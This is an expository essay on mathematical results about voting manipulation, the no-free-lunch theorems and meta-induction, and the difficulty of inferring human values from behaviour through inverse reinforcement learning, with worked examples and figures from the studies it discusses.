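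In 1991 Bartholdi and James Orlin proved that the single transferable vote (STV) is NP-hard to manipulate, even for one voter in an election with one winner. STV repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those ballots to the next candidate listed, so a voter who changes an early elimination may change every later round. This result mattered more than the one about chess tie-breaks, because Ireland elects its president by STV and Australia uses it for its House of Representatives.

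Later results showed that the difficulty of manipulation depends on details such as how many voters are manipulating and whether votes are weighted. One voter can manipulate Borda's rule efficiently, but finding the right ballots for two voters working together is NP-hard. If votes have different weights, as shareholders' votes do, manipulation can be hard with only three candidates. Suppose each voter vetoes one candidate and the least vetoed wins. A coalition that wants A to win may have to divide the weight of its vetoes almost equally between B and C, and deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with the same total is NP-complete.

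### Why worst-case hardness is not enough

If a problem is NP-hard, then (assuming P ≠ NP) no efficient method solves every case, but one might still solve 99% of them. Worst-case results are usually strong because they rule out every failure of a system. A proof that manipulation is NP-hard only rules out an efficient manipulator who never fails, which is much less than a defence needs.

Bartholdi and colleagues knew this, and answered that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is also a worst-case result, since it shows that some elections are open to manipulation but not how many. The comparison between the two theorems is fair, but it doesn't help an organiser who wants to stop manipulation. They also said that they would have preferred a proof of dependable hardness, which seemed out of reach, and that effective rules of thumb for manipulators would make their idea less important in practice.

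*Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) defends worst-case results as a necessary first step. If an efficient method solves every case of a problem, there is no point in asking how often the problem is hard. This is a good reason to start with NP-hardness, but not to rely on it.

Conitzer and Sandholm asked whether any voting rule could make manipulation hard in most cases, and found a simple method of manipulation that works for many rules. The manipulators try any set of ballots and note the winner, W. Then they try ranking each other candidate first in turn, with W last, and stop if the winner changes.

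This procedure always finds the manipulation if two conditions hold. First, the manipulators must be able to make either of exactly two candidates win. Second, if they can make a candidate win, then when they all rank that candidate first, the candidate they all rank last must not win. A voting rule whose winner can be computed efficiently therefore cannot be usually hard to manipulate if most of its manipulable elections meet these conditions.

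To see how often both conditions hold, Conitzer and Sandholm generated 1,000 manipulable elections for each of several settings. With three candidates and voters who leaned slightly towards a common ranking, the share that met both approached 100% for every common rule they tested as the number of voters grew. With completely random votes, the share was still above 70% in large elections. It was lower for STV with five candidates, though they counted doubtful STV cases as not meeting the conditions.

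Some voting rules escape this result, but hardly in a useful way. For instance, a rule could ignore every ballot that doesn't include the solution to a difficult factoring problem, but this would make voting hard as well as manipulation. A rule could instead make it hard to work out the winner, but officials would still need a practical way to find the winner, and manipulators could use it too.

### How often a random lie succeeds

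Conitzer and Sandholm's result depends on what reasonable rules are like. Other researchers proved results about nearly all rules, but assumed that voters choose their rankings independently and that every ranking is equally likely. They measured how far a rule is from being strategy-proof by ε, the share of all possible sets of ballots whose winner would have to change to make the rule strategy-proof.

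Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan obtained the first general result, for three options, in 2008. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, which they wrote with Nathan Keller, covers rules that are at least a distance ε from any rule that has a dictator or only two possible winners. If a randomly chosen voter submits a random ranking, the chance that this voter gains is at least a constant times ε⁶/*n*, where *n* is the number of voters. The proof shows that a rule with very few opportunities for manipulation would yield a procedure that meets Arrow's independence condition and rarely produces cycles. Quantitative versions of Arrow's theorem imply that such a procedure must be close to one of a few unacceptable kinds.

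We can learn little about computational hardness from the three-option result, because a voter has only six ballots to try. *The Geometry of Manipulation* (Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, 2009) proved a similar result for four or more options, but only for rules that treat all options alike. Many common rules don't quite do this, because of how they break ties.

Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed that restriction. Suppose *n* voters choose among *k* options, where *k* is at least 3, and the rule is at least ε away from every strategy-proof rule. The probability that some voter can gain by rearranging at most four neighbouring options on their ballot is then at least

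ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ *n*⁶⁷ *k*¹⁶⁶).

Even a random change to a ballot can help the voter. If we choose a voter at random, then choose four neighbouring options on that voter's ballot at random and shuffle them, the chance that the voter prefers the new result is at least ε¹⁵ / (10⁴¹ *n*⁶⁸ *k*¹⁶⁷).

*n* and *k* appear only to fixed powers, which matters in theory because, for hardness to hide nearly all manipulations, the chance of finding one by such simple guessing would have to shrink faster than that as elections grew.

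The bound is almost useless in practice. With 100 voters, four options and ε = 0.1, the first formula gives about 10⁻²⁸⁸. The original theorem gives a stronger bound, because it guarantees that at least one of the roughly 10¹³⁸ possible sets of ballots is manipulable. The newer bound is stronger only above about 225 voters. Mossel and Rácz point out that their bounds are not tight and that they did not try to optimise them.

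The assumption of random votes is also unrealistic, and a small minority of voters might account for all the successful lies. So the theorems don't show that a typical voter can easily manipulate a typical election. Isaksson and colleagues conclude more cautiously that hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely".

### Experiments

The experiments are more useful to someone running an election. In *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, Walsh (2010) generated millions of STV elections and searched each one for a ballot that would make a chosen candidate win. In almost every case, the search quickly found one or proved that none existed. With 128 voters and 128 candidates, it took about three minutes on average on an ordinary computer of the time.

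With the number of voters fixed, the search took about 0.8% more steps for each extra candidate, compared with 62% in the published worst-case bound. The steps increased much faster when voters and candidates increased together, from about 960 with 64 of each to about 159,000 with 128 of each, though few real elections have 128 candidates. Walsh got similar results with votes sampled from real decisions, including one in which ten teams of scientists ranked 32 possible routes for a NASA spacecraft.

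"Easy" here includes the many elections in which a single voter could not change the result. Under plurality, one voter matters only if the leading candidates are nearly tied, and with random votes the chance of this falls roughly as 1/√*n*. Coalitions are more of a threat. In Walsh's experiments, a group of about √*n* people (about 100 if there are 10,000 other voters) who all cast the same ballot could make a randomly chosen candidate win about half the time.

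Walsh did find hard cases in an earlier study of weighted vetoes, when the other votes were highly correlated and left the election evenly balanced. Adding even one independent voter made manipulation easy again.

These studies assume that the manipulator knows everyone else's vote. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) describes a study by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit that drops this assumption. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates, and varied how much information the networks received. The networks learned to manipulate Borda's rule fairly easily, but instant runoff, which is STV with one winner, was harder for them to manipulate.

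Six candidates allow only 720 ballots, so the number of possible ballots can't explain the difference. STV may well be harder to manipulate in practice, but probably because a ballot's effect is hard to predict without knowing the other votes. To be cautious, Bartholdi and colleagues had assumed that the manipulator knows those votes.

### What the failed defence produced

Computational hardness failed as a general way around the theorem. The idea was that manipulations would still exist but be hard to find, and they usually turned out to be easy to find. The approach was much more successful as research.

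Conitzer and Walsh trace a subfield of research to the 1989 proposal. That subfield is now part of computational social choice, which also studies problems such as how to divide goods fairly. The *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*, edited by Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, has thirty-six contributors. A field's size is weak evidence of its value, but some of this field's methods also apply to problems with no dishonest voters. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) notes that calculating how changes in votes affect a result has uses unrelated to insincere voting. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) studies the difficulty of manipulating the leaderboards that rank AI systems.

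Not all of this work has lasting value. Researchers have classified many voting rules as easy or hard to manipulate, with one manipulator or several, with and without weights, and under different ways of breaking ties. Much of this was meant to help people choose a safe rule, which it can't do if the rules classified as hard to manipulate are usually easy to manipulate. Lakatos's complaint about researchers who solve only the problems they have created seems partly justified here.

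The other main result is a stronger impossibility theorem. Gibbard and Satterthwaite left open whether a good rule could be manipulable in only a vanishingly small share of elections. The quantitative theorems show that, for random votes, this share can shrink no faster than a fixed inverse power of the numbers of voters and options. Someone might have proved them without the work on hardness, since quantitative versions of Arrow's theorem already existed. But these researchers cared about the case of many options largely because of its implications for computational hardness.

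Isaksson and colleagues also obtained a result in geometry. They represent every possible set of ballots as a point, join two points if they differ in one person's ballot, and colour each point by its winner. Mathematicians could already show that the border between two regions must be large. Isaksson and colleagues showed that the places where three or more colours meet must also be numerous, which they believe was the first such result for more than two regions.

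Some researchers have recently studied how easily people notice opportunities to manipulate. Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill proposed in 2020 that a manipulation is obvious if it looks better than honesty when comparing only the best and worst results of each. Many familiar rules can be manipulated, but not obviously. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) extends the idea to coalitions. Non-obviousness is a weaker defence than computational hardness, because a voter with a computer or a well-informed adviser can still find manipulations that aren't obvious.

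## The no-free-lunch theorems: assumptions that make learning possible

The quantitative theorems about voting assume that every ranking is equally likely. The no-free-lunch theorems make a similar assumption about the problems a learner might face. They imply that no method of learning from examples is better than guessing when averaged over all possible problems.

David Wolpert published the best-known version in 1996. Three inputs and two labels are enough to illustrate it. Suppose a wood contains three kinds of mushroom, A, B and C, each either edible or poisonous, so there are eight possible labellings. A learner finds out that A and B are edible and has to guess about C. Two labellings fit what the learner knows, one with C edible and one with C poisonous, so either guess is right in exactly one of them. The same holds whatever the learner finds out about A and B, so every learner is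 right about C in four of the eight labellings.

Wolpert's theorem extends this to any finite number of inputs. Every learner correctly labels exactly half of the inputs it has not seen, averaged over all ways of assigning each input one of two labels. The average excludes inputs the learner has seen, because it could have memorised their labels.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example in which even the spread of successes is the same for every method. Someone predicts on each of three mornings whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier breakfasts turned out. There are 128 possible methods and eight possible histories. Every method gets all three mornings right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in another three, and none right in the last.

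This seems to undermine standard practices such as cross-validation, which holds back part of the data and picks the learner that does best on it. Averaged over all labellings, anti-cross-validation, which picks the learner that does worst, performs just as well on unseen inputs.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a matching result about search. A search algorithm looks for a point with a low cost among finitely many points, and learns the cost of a point only by checking it. Let *d* be the series of costs an algorithm finds in its first *m* checks, not counting repeat visits. For any two algorithms *a*₁ and *a*₂,

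Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂),

where each sum runs over all possible cost functions *f*. The reason is the same as with the mushrooms. Whichever new point an algorithm checks, every cost is equally common there among the functions that fit what it has found so far. So an algorithm that always moves uphill is no better on average at finding the highest point than one that always moves downhill.

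### What the average assumes

Giving every labelling the same weight means treating each unseen label as a fair coin toss, independent of the labels already seen, which makes learning impossible. George Boole made this point in 1854 about drawing coloured balls from a bag, and several of Wolpert's early critics concluded that his theorem describes only such a world.

Wolpert never claimed that the real world is uniform, and he accepts that some algorithms work better than others in practice. He argues that knowing the world isn't uniform does not tell us which algorithm to use, since a non-uniform world could just as well favour anti-cross-validation. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) adds that the result still holds if we average over all probability distributions on problems instead of over the problems themselves.

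Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert's equal weights need justification as much as unequal ones do. They prefer a weaker theorem that needs no weights: for any method that uses only data, there is a problem on which it does badly and another method does well. In a textbook version, a learner that sees at most half of the possible inputs has an expected error of at least 1/4 on some problem that another learner solves perfectly. This rules out a universal learner, but it is a worst-case result and doesn't show how well a learner will do on the problems people actually have.

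### An exact boundary for search

In 2001 Chris Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley worked out exactly when the search theorem applies. All algorithms do equally well on a set of cost functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, which means that shuffling the costs of any function in the set among the points always gives a function in the set.

Suppose one of three boxes contains a prize. The possibilities are 100, 010 and 001, where 1 marks the prize. Shuffling the digits of any of these always gives one of the three, so the set is closed under shuffling. Any search that doesn't reopen boxes finds the prize on the first try in one case, the second in another and the third in the other. If we learn that the third box is empty, only 100 and 010 remain. Shuffling can now produce 001, which is not in the set, and a search that starts with the third box wastes a step.

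Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint showed in 2003 that closed sets are rare. For each possible number of prizes, a closed set must contain either all the functions with that number or none of them. With ten boxes there are 1,024 functions, which fall into 11 groups according to their number of prizes, from zero to ten. So 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 of the 2¹⁰²⁴ − 1 non-empty sets of functions are closed, or about one in 10³⁰⁵.

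The count is less reassuring than it looks because it treats all sets of functions as equally important, which is the kind of averaging that critics reject in Wolpert's theorem. Igel and Toussaint argue more convincingly that nearby points usually have similar values in practice. For example, if the height of a hill path never changes by more than a metre from one step to the next, shuffling the heights would normally break that pattern, so the set of such paths isn't closed under permutation.

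This boundary has some claim to being a structural gain, because it is exact and corrects the belief that the theorem needs an average over all possible functions, since three functions can be enough. But closure under permutation nearly restates the idea that a point's position gives no clue to the function's value there. The boundary also doesn't measure how much an algorithm can gain. Removing one of the 252 functions with five prizes from the full set of 1,024 breaks the closure but hardly changes how well any search does on average. Mossel's quantitative version of Arrow's theorem is more informative here, because it relates how often cycles occur to how far a procedure is from an unacceptable one.

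The boundary also applies only to search, so the gain is real but modest. When one of three boxes holds a prize, all searches are equally good, but a learner who knows there is one prize and has opened two boxes can always say what is in the third.

### A preference for simplicity

Most people would guess that mushroom C is edible if A and B are, because that is the simplest pattern. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that a preference for simple patterns is enough to learn in a very wide range of real problems. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a fixed language that outputs the data. A short program can print a million alternating 0s and 1s, but a list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the list, because there are far fewer short programs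 than long strings. At most one in 512 strings of a given length has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string.

An equal average over all datasets therefore gives nearly all the weight to data without a pattern. Goldblum and colleagues use this to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem. If the labels are random, then with high probability no classifier whose program is short compared with the dataset does noticeably better than chance. A network that predicts labels well can be used to compress them. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of most of the tables they tested to well below the size that random labels would need.

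They then tested whether neural networks favour simple patterns. They turned tables of data, such as airline delays and clicks on adverts, into images with one pixel per column, and trained a small network designed for photographs on them. It learned well even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated. They calculated a guarantee from the network's training errors, the number of examples and how compressible the network was, and this guarantee accounted for most of the network's accuracy on new data.

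Another experiment tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on number sequences generated by short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + *i*) × *i*. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula, and the largest version favoured simple sequences more strongly than much smaller versions did. GPT-3 could have learned this preference from human writing, but untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights also produced simple sequences more often than coin tosses would.

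Goldblum and colleagues also argue that a computer can choose the model for each problem without an expert. Suppose it picks the best of 100 million models using 20,000 held-out examples. With more than 99% probability, the chosen model's error on new data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the held-out data. (Their formula actually gives about 2.4.) The guarantee is impressive, but it covers only the gap between the two errors. It would still hold if the labels were random, even though nearly all the models would then be wrong about half the time on both sets of data.

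One objection is that simplicity depends on the language. Translating programs from one language to another adds at most a fixed length, which hardly matters for very long data but can matter a lot for short data. In a language with a one-letter command for a certain list of coin tosses, that list would be simple. In the GPT-3 experiment, simplicity likewise depends on which operations the designers allowed in the formulas.

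A preference for simplicity also helps only if the world is simple in the relevant way. The evidence that it is comes from past data, which have been compressible, and we need induction to conclude that future data will be too. The past data are also probably a biased sample, since people mostly collect and publish data in which they expect to find a pattern. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) concludes that a preference for simplicity can be justified relative to a model, but not absolutely.

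*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends the most general form of this approach, Solomonoff induction, which considers all computable patterns and favours those with short programs. The method assumes that the environment has some structure, without specifying which. This assumption is very weak compared with what it makes possible. Scientists also preferred simple theories long before anyone proved a no-free-lunch theorem. But no computer can carry out the method exactly, and simplicity doesn't settle every inference problem, such as working out what people value from how they behave.

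### Guarantees relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald instead distinguish methods that use only data, which must have some bias built in, from the many standard methods that also require a model from the user, such as a set of candidate rules. Theorists can prove that methods of the second kind make good use of whatever model the user supplies.

The simplest such method chooses the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. If the set contains *N* rules and there are *n* training examples, the expected error of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best rule in the set by at most

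√(ln *N* / 2*n*).

With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, this bound is 1.9 percentage points. It holds whatever the correct labels are, provided that the training and future examples come independently from the same source. A method that chooses the rule with the most training mistakes comes equally close to the worst rule in the set. Given a model, there is therefore a clear reason to prefer the method that chooses the rule with the fewest.

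This is compatible with Wolpert's theorem, under which the two methods are equally good on average. For nearly all labellings of a large set of inputs, every rule in a small set is wrong about half the time, so the best rule is hardly better than the worst. Choosing well brings a large advantage only in the few labellings that fit the model. In Wolpert's average, tiny losses on the many other labellings cancel this advantage, and each of these losses is within the margin that the guarantee allows.

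Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the user still has to choose the model, and that the best rule in a bad model may be no better than a coin flip. They expect that anyone who asks for a justification of the model, and then of the assumptions behind it, will soon leave machine learning for the general problem of induction. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) makes a similar point about attempts to automate the choice, since any procedure for deciding whether assumptions are adequate relies on assumptions of its own.

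This moves the difficulty to a place where it is easier to address. A doctor who wants to predict infections may have good evidence about which measurements matter, and doesn't need a theory about whether nature in general is regular. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that the account fits neural networks less well, because it is hard to say where the method ends and the model begins. This gap is serious because so much of machine learning now relies on neural networks.

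### Problems with free lunches

Algorithms with the same average performance can still differ in useful ways. Wolpert and Macready pointed out that one search algorithm may beat another by a wide margin on a few functions and lose by a narrow margin on many. Someone who mainly wants to avoid falling far behind the other algorithm then has a reason to prefer the first.

Wolpert and Macready showed in 2005 that in coevolution, where candidates improve by competing with one another, even algorithms' average performance over all problems can differ. For example, suppose you must choose between moves A and B, and your opponent has two possible replies to each. Each of the four combinations is a win or a loss, so there are 16 possible games. You may test two combinations before choosing, and your choice succeeds only if it wins against both replies.

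| What you test | How you choose | Games in which you succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Both replies to A | A if it won both times, otherwise B | 7 of 16 |
| One reply to A and one to B | A if it won, otherwise B | 6 of 16 |

The first plan is better, even though we have assumed nothing about which games are likely. The original search theorem doesn't apply because in it an algorithm's score depends only on the values it has found, while success here also depends on replies you never tested. This is a real free lunch, and it shows which condition the theorem needed. But it doesn't help with the mushrooms, where the learner has to predict something it has no information about.

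### Meta-induction

In the eighteenth century David Hume asked what justifies induction, the practice of expecting past patterns to continue. Logic can't justify it, because a future unlike the past involves no contradiction. Its past success can't justify it either, because expecting that success to continue is itself induction. In the twentieth century Hans Reichenbach replied that induction might still be the best method available, even without a guarantee that it will work. He could not rule out that something else, such as a genuine clairvoyant, would do better.

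Gerhard Schurz answers by applying induction to methods of prediction instead of to events. A meta-inductivist tracks how well every accessible method has done and uses the successful ones. If a genuine clairvoyant makes public predictions, the meta-inductivist will learn to follow the clairvoyant.

Simply copying the method with the best record isn't safe, because a deceptive rival could predict well until someone copies it and badly afterwards. Schurz (2023), in *In Search for Optimal Methods*, therefore recommends a weighted average of all the predictions, with weights that grow exponentially with past success. Events and predictions are numbers between 0 and 1, and the loss in each round can be the distance between them. With *m* accessible methods, the meta-inductivist's average loss after *n* rounds exceeds that of the best method by at most

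1.77 · √(ln *m* / *n*).

This excess is called regret. With ten methods, the limit on regret is 8.5 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 2.7 after 10,000. The limit holds for every possible sequence of events, including one an adversary designed.

The proof is short if we know the number of rounds in advance. We choose a positive number η and give each method the weight *e*^(−η*L*), where *L* is its total loss so far.

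1. At the start, every method has weight 1, so the total weight is *m*.
2. In a round where the weighted average loses *l*, the total weight shrinks at least to *e*^(−η*l* + η²/8) times what it was. This uses a standard inequality about averages of exponentials.
3. After *n* rounds, the total weight is therefore at most *m* · *e*^(−η*M* + *n*η²/8), where *M* is the meta-inductivist's total loss.
4. The total can't be less than the weight of the best method, *e*^(−η*B*), where *B* is that method's total loss. Taking logarithms gives *M* − *B* ≤ (ln *m*)/η + *n*η/8.
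5. Setting η = √(8 ln *m* / *n*) makes the right-hand side √(*n* ln *m* / 2), so the average regret is at most √(ln *m* / 2*n*).

Schurz's constant is larger because his version doesn't need to know when the game will end.

From this, Schurz builds a two-step answer to Hume. First, mathematics shows, without assuming anything about the future, that it is reasonable to add meta-induction to whatever methods one has. Second, ordinary inductive methods have so far been more successful than the alternatives, so meta-induction favours them. He argues that the second step is not circular, because the first has already justified learning from track records.

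### Wolpert's objection and Schurz's reply

Wolpert objects that a meta-inductivist is just another learner. Averaged over all sequences of events, its yes-or-no predictions are wrong half the time, like any other learner's. He regards the regret guarantee as the kind of free lunch that appears when one compares methods case by case, and argues that such comparisons give no reason to prefer a method under standard Bayesian decision theory. He also thinks the guarantee has little to do with science, where people compare only a few theories and don't revise them after each observation.

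The two theorems are compatible because Wolpert's concerns a method's average success, while Schurz's concerns how far the meta-inductivist falls short of the best accessible method. Suppose the events are 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, and the accessible methods are "always heads" and "always tails". Whichever of the two does better will be right about 50.4% of the time on average. The meta-inductivist scores 50% on average, as Wolpert's theorem requires, and this is close to the better method's score, as Schurz's theorem requires. Schurz proves that we won't do much worse than the best method we can observe, but that method may be hardly better than guessing.

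The remaining disagreement is about whether Wolpert's average matters. Schurz replies in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023) that equal weights give probability zero to the infinite sequences in which meta-induction has a lasting advantage over worse methods. Anyone who adopts them is certain from the start that no intelligent method will beat chance in the long run. Schurz sees no reason to exclude the sequences given probability zero, of which there are uncountably many.

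Wolpert had tried to avoid this reply by averaging over all probability distributions. Schurz answers that this only brings back the equal weights at a higher level. He is right, because averaging equally over all distributions on whole sequences gives every sequence the same probability, by symmetry. But he illustrates the point poorly, with an event whose probability is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, which makes its overall probability 1/2. If that unknown probability stays the same from round to round, a person who sees the event happen several times should expect it again, and so can learn.

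Wolpert also describes a rival, anti-cross-validation, that sometimes beats meta-induction. Suppose one method predicts whichever event has been more common so far, and another predicts the less common one. Cross-validation follows the method with the better record, and anti-cross-validation follows the one with the worse record. Apart from ties, cross-validation and anti-cross-validation always disagree, so their error rates add up to 1. (Wolpert's paper mistakenly gives 1/2.) If all events are the same, anti-cross-validation is always wrong. By the no-free-lunch theorem, it must then be right more than half the time under some other distribution, so cross-validation does worse than chance there.

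Schurz accepts this, but points out that his theorem covers only accessible methods. If the meta-inductivist can see the rival's predictions, it will learn to follow them. Schurz has the stronger argument here, because his guarantee holds for every sequence, however the sequences are weighted. Wolpert is still right that the guarantee gives no reason to expect success, but Schurz doesn't claim that it does.

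### From meta-induction back to induction

The second step of Schurz's answer to Hume is weaker. Henderson objected that it needs an untenable assumption about how closely induction approximates meta-induction. Schurz (2023) agreed that her version of the assumption is too strong, but argued that a much weaker one is enough. Sterkenburg argued that the step supports induction at most for the next prediction. Schurz (2024) addresses this objection in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*.

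Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, grants the first step and raises two problems for the second. One is that we have to know which methods count as inductive before we can check their record. Schurz and Paul Thorn had suggested using John Norton's theory, in which background facts in each field determine which inferences are good. But these facts can conflict with the track record. For example, Marie Curie inferred that radium chloride has the same crystal form as barium chloride. A known principle about crystals made this a good inference, although her method did not yet have a better record than its rivals.

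Bakshi's other problem is harder to answer. Many methods have the same record as induction so far but will disagree with it later. One of them predicts whatever induction predicts until the end of next year, and the opposite from then on. We cannot tell today from any track record which to follow, just as we could not work out C's label from the labels of A and B.

Suppose the accessible methods include one for every possible sequence of *n* yes-or-no events. Then *m* = 2ⁿ, and the regret formula gives a limit of 1.77 · √(ln 2), or about 1.47, however long the game lasts. Since no loss can exceed 1, this limit guarantees nothing. Schurz's theorem for a growing list of methods therefore requires the list to grow less than exponentially. Meta-induction replaces an assumption about the world with a limit on how many methods we compare. That limit is easy to meet, because nobody can keep track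 of 2ⁿ methods for long. But we then exclude the strange rivals because we can't follow them all, not because we have evidence against them.

Even so, the regret theorem is useful to people who don't care about Hume. Computer scientists developed the theory behind it to combine the advice of several forecasters, and the theory also applies to choosing between actions whose payoffs are unknown.

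## Inferring human values from behaviour: the missing assumption about rationality

The no-free-lunch theorems show that examples alone never determine what an unseen case will be like. A program that tries to learn what a person wants has a worse problem, because it gets no labelled examples and observes only what the person does.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers people's goals from their actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. The program then looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning works back from the policy to the reward function. An incorrect reward function is harmless to researchers who only want to imitate an expert, as long as the imitation works, but it has to be correct for those who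 want a machine to pursue what people really want.

### Many explanations for one habit

Tom sets his alarm for six every night. Every morning he switches it off and goes back to sleep. Here are four explanations:

| What Tom wants | How he chooses | What a helpful machine would do |
|---|---|---|
| To set alarms and to sleep late | He always does what he wants most | Leave him alone |
| Not to set alarms, and to get up at six | He always does what he wants least | Hide the clock and drag him out of bed |
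| Nothing | He follows a fixed routine, whatever he wants | Anything, since it makes no difference |
| To get up at six | He plans sensibly at night and gives in when he is sleepy | Put the clock on the other side of the room |

All four explanations predict exactly the same behaviour, though most people would choose the last. In the first, the reward is 1 for each thing Tom does and 0 for each alternative, and a rational planner picks the highest reward. In the second, every 1 becomes −1 and the planner picks the lowest reward. In the third, the reward is always 0.

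Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair (*p*, *R*), where *R* is a reward function and *p* is a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair fits if *p*(*R*) is the policy we observe. They prove that every reward function fits when paired with a suitable planner. Their one-line proof uses the planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward function is.

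Watching Tom for longer would not help, because the theorem holds even for a machine that can correctly predict what he would do in every situation. Brcic and Yampolskiy therefore list the theorem as an indistinguishability result. Some ambiguities about rewards are harmless, such as whether all of Tom's rewards are doubled, which doesn't change what is best for him, but this one can be very harmful. Using a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the machine does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

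### Why simplicity does not help

A natural response is to pick the simplest pair that fits the behaviour, as scientists do with theories. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, so the simplest pair is the one with the shortest program.

1. Any pair that fits can be turned into a program for the person's behaviour by adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward. So no pair that fits is much simpler than the behaviour itself.
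2. A program for the behaviour can be turned into any of the first three explanations of Tom by adding a few more lines. So these are about as simple as a pair can be.
3. If (*p*, *R*) fits, we can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back. The new pair also fits and is hardly any longer. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

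The argument assumes a programming language in which such small changes take little code, which seems fair. Measures that also count running time don't solve the problem, since the empty-reward pair runs about as fast as the behaviour itself.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable pair is more complex than these three. It would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people disagree about which choices are rational, and that in thousands of years of trying, nobody has found a simple way to infer human values from behaviour.

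The conjecture is less secure. If Tom's brain does combine wants with flawed planning, the shortest program for his behaviour might do the same, and then the reasonable pair would be about as simple as the others. But the reversed pair would still be just as simple, so the conclusion that simplicity is not enough doesn't depend on the conjecture.

### Assuming that people are nearly rational

Most methods assume that people usually choose what is better for them and make random mistakes. In the standard version, called Boltzmann rationality, a person choosing between two options picks the better one with probability

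1 / (1 + *e*^(−β*d*)),

where *d* is the difference in value and β measures how reliably the person chooses. If β is 1 and *d* is 2, this is 88%.

The assumption has independent support, since people mostly do things for reasons, and it rules out the reversed and empty explanations. But it treats every regular mistake as a preference. If Tom gets up one morning in ten, a program with β = 1 will estimate that he values sleeping late about 2.2 more than getting up.

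One can instead build in a known bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A program that models people as underestimating how long tasks take will correctly explain the missed deadline. A program that models the student as overvaluing immediate pleasures might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the paper so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

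A person's bias can make their values easier to infer if the program models that bias correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour reveals nothing about the rewards. An over-optimistic person goes for the larger reward, so the program can infer which one it is.

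### Saying what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions" about what people value or what counts as a mistake. Observation can't supply these. People must already share some of them, since they routinely judge one another's motives and often agree.

The post *Normative assumptions* considers the assumption that people are right when they express regret. Suppose Tom says at nine o'clock that he wishes he had got up. To keep the reversed explanation, we would now have to say that Tom gets things backwards when he acts but not when he speaks. That requires a more complicated planner, so a preference for simplicity now counts against the reversed explanation. The post treats such an assumption as neither correct nor incorrect in itself, and judges it by whether it gives a good definition of what people want. It will sometimes give a bad one, for instance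 if Tom only expresses regret because his boss is listening.

Another option is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and stays in, although her opponent Bob is betting as if his is stronger. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may want Bob to win and be relying on his confidence. If we could see that her decision came from calculating the odds, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first have to identify which of her brain activity was that calculation, and that takes assumptions too.

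### Learning biases from tasks with known rewards

Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn people's biases instead of having a programmer specify them. They simulated agents that moved around small grids containing seven squares with rewards or penalties. Some agents were rational, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or easily tempted by nearby rewards. They simulated each type with and without random errors.

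A neural network first used 7,000 grids with known rewards to learn how an agent planned, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 other grids. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that one could collect by planning with the inferred rewards. The averages for agents with and without random errors come from the paper's results for each agent.

| How the program modelled the agents | Without random errors | With random errors | All agents |
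|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Learned without known rewards, starting from a rational planner | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Assumed Boltzmann rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Assumed perfect rationality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Assumed perfect rationality, with an exact planner instead of a network | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |
| Learned without known rewards or a rational starting point | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

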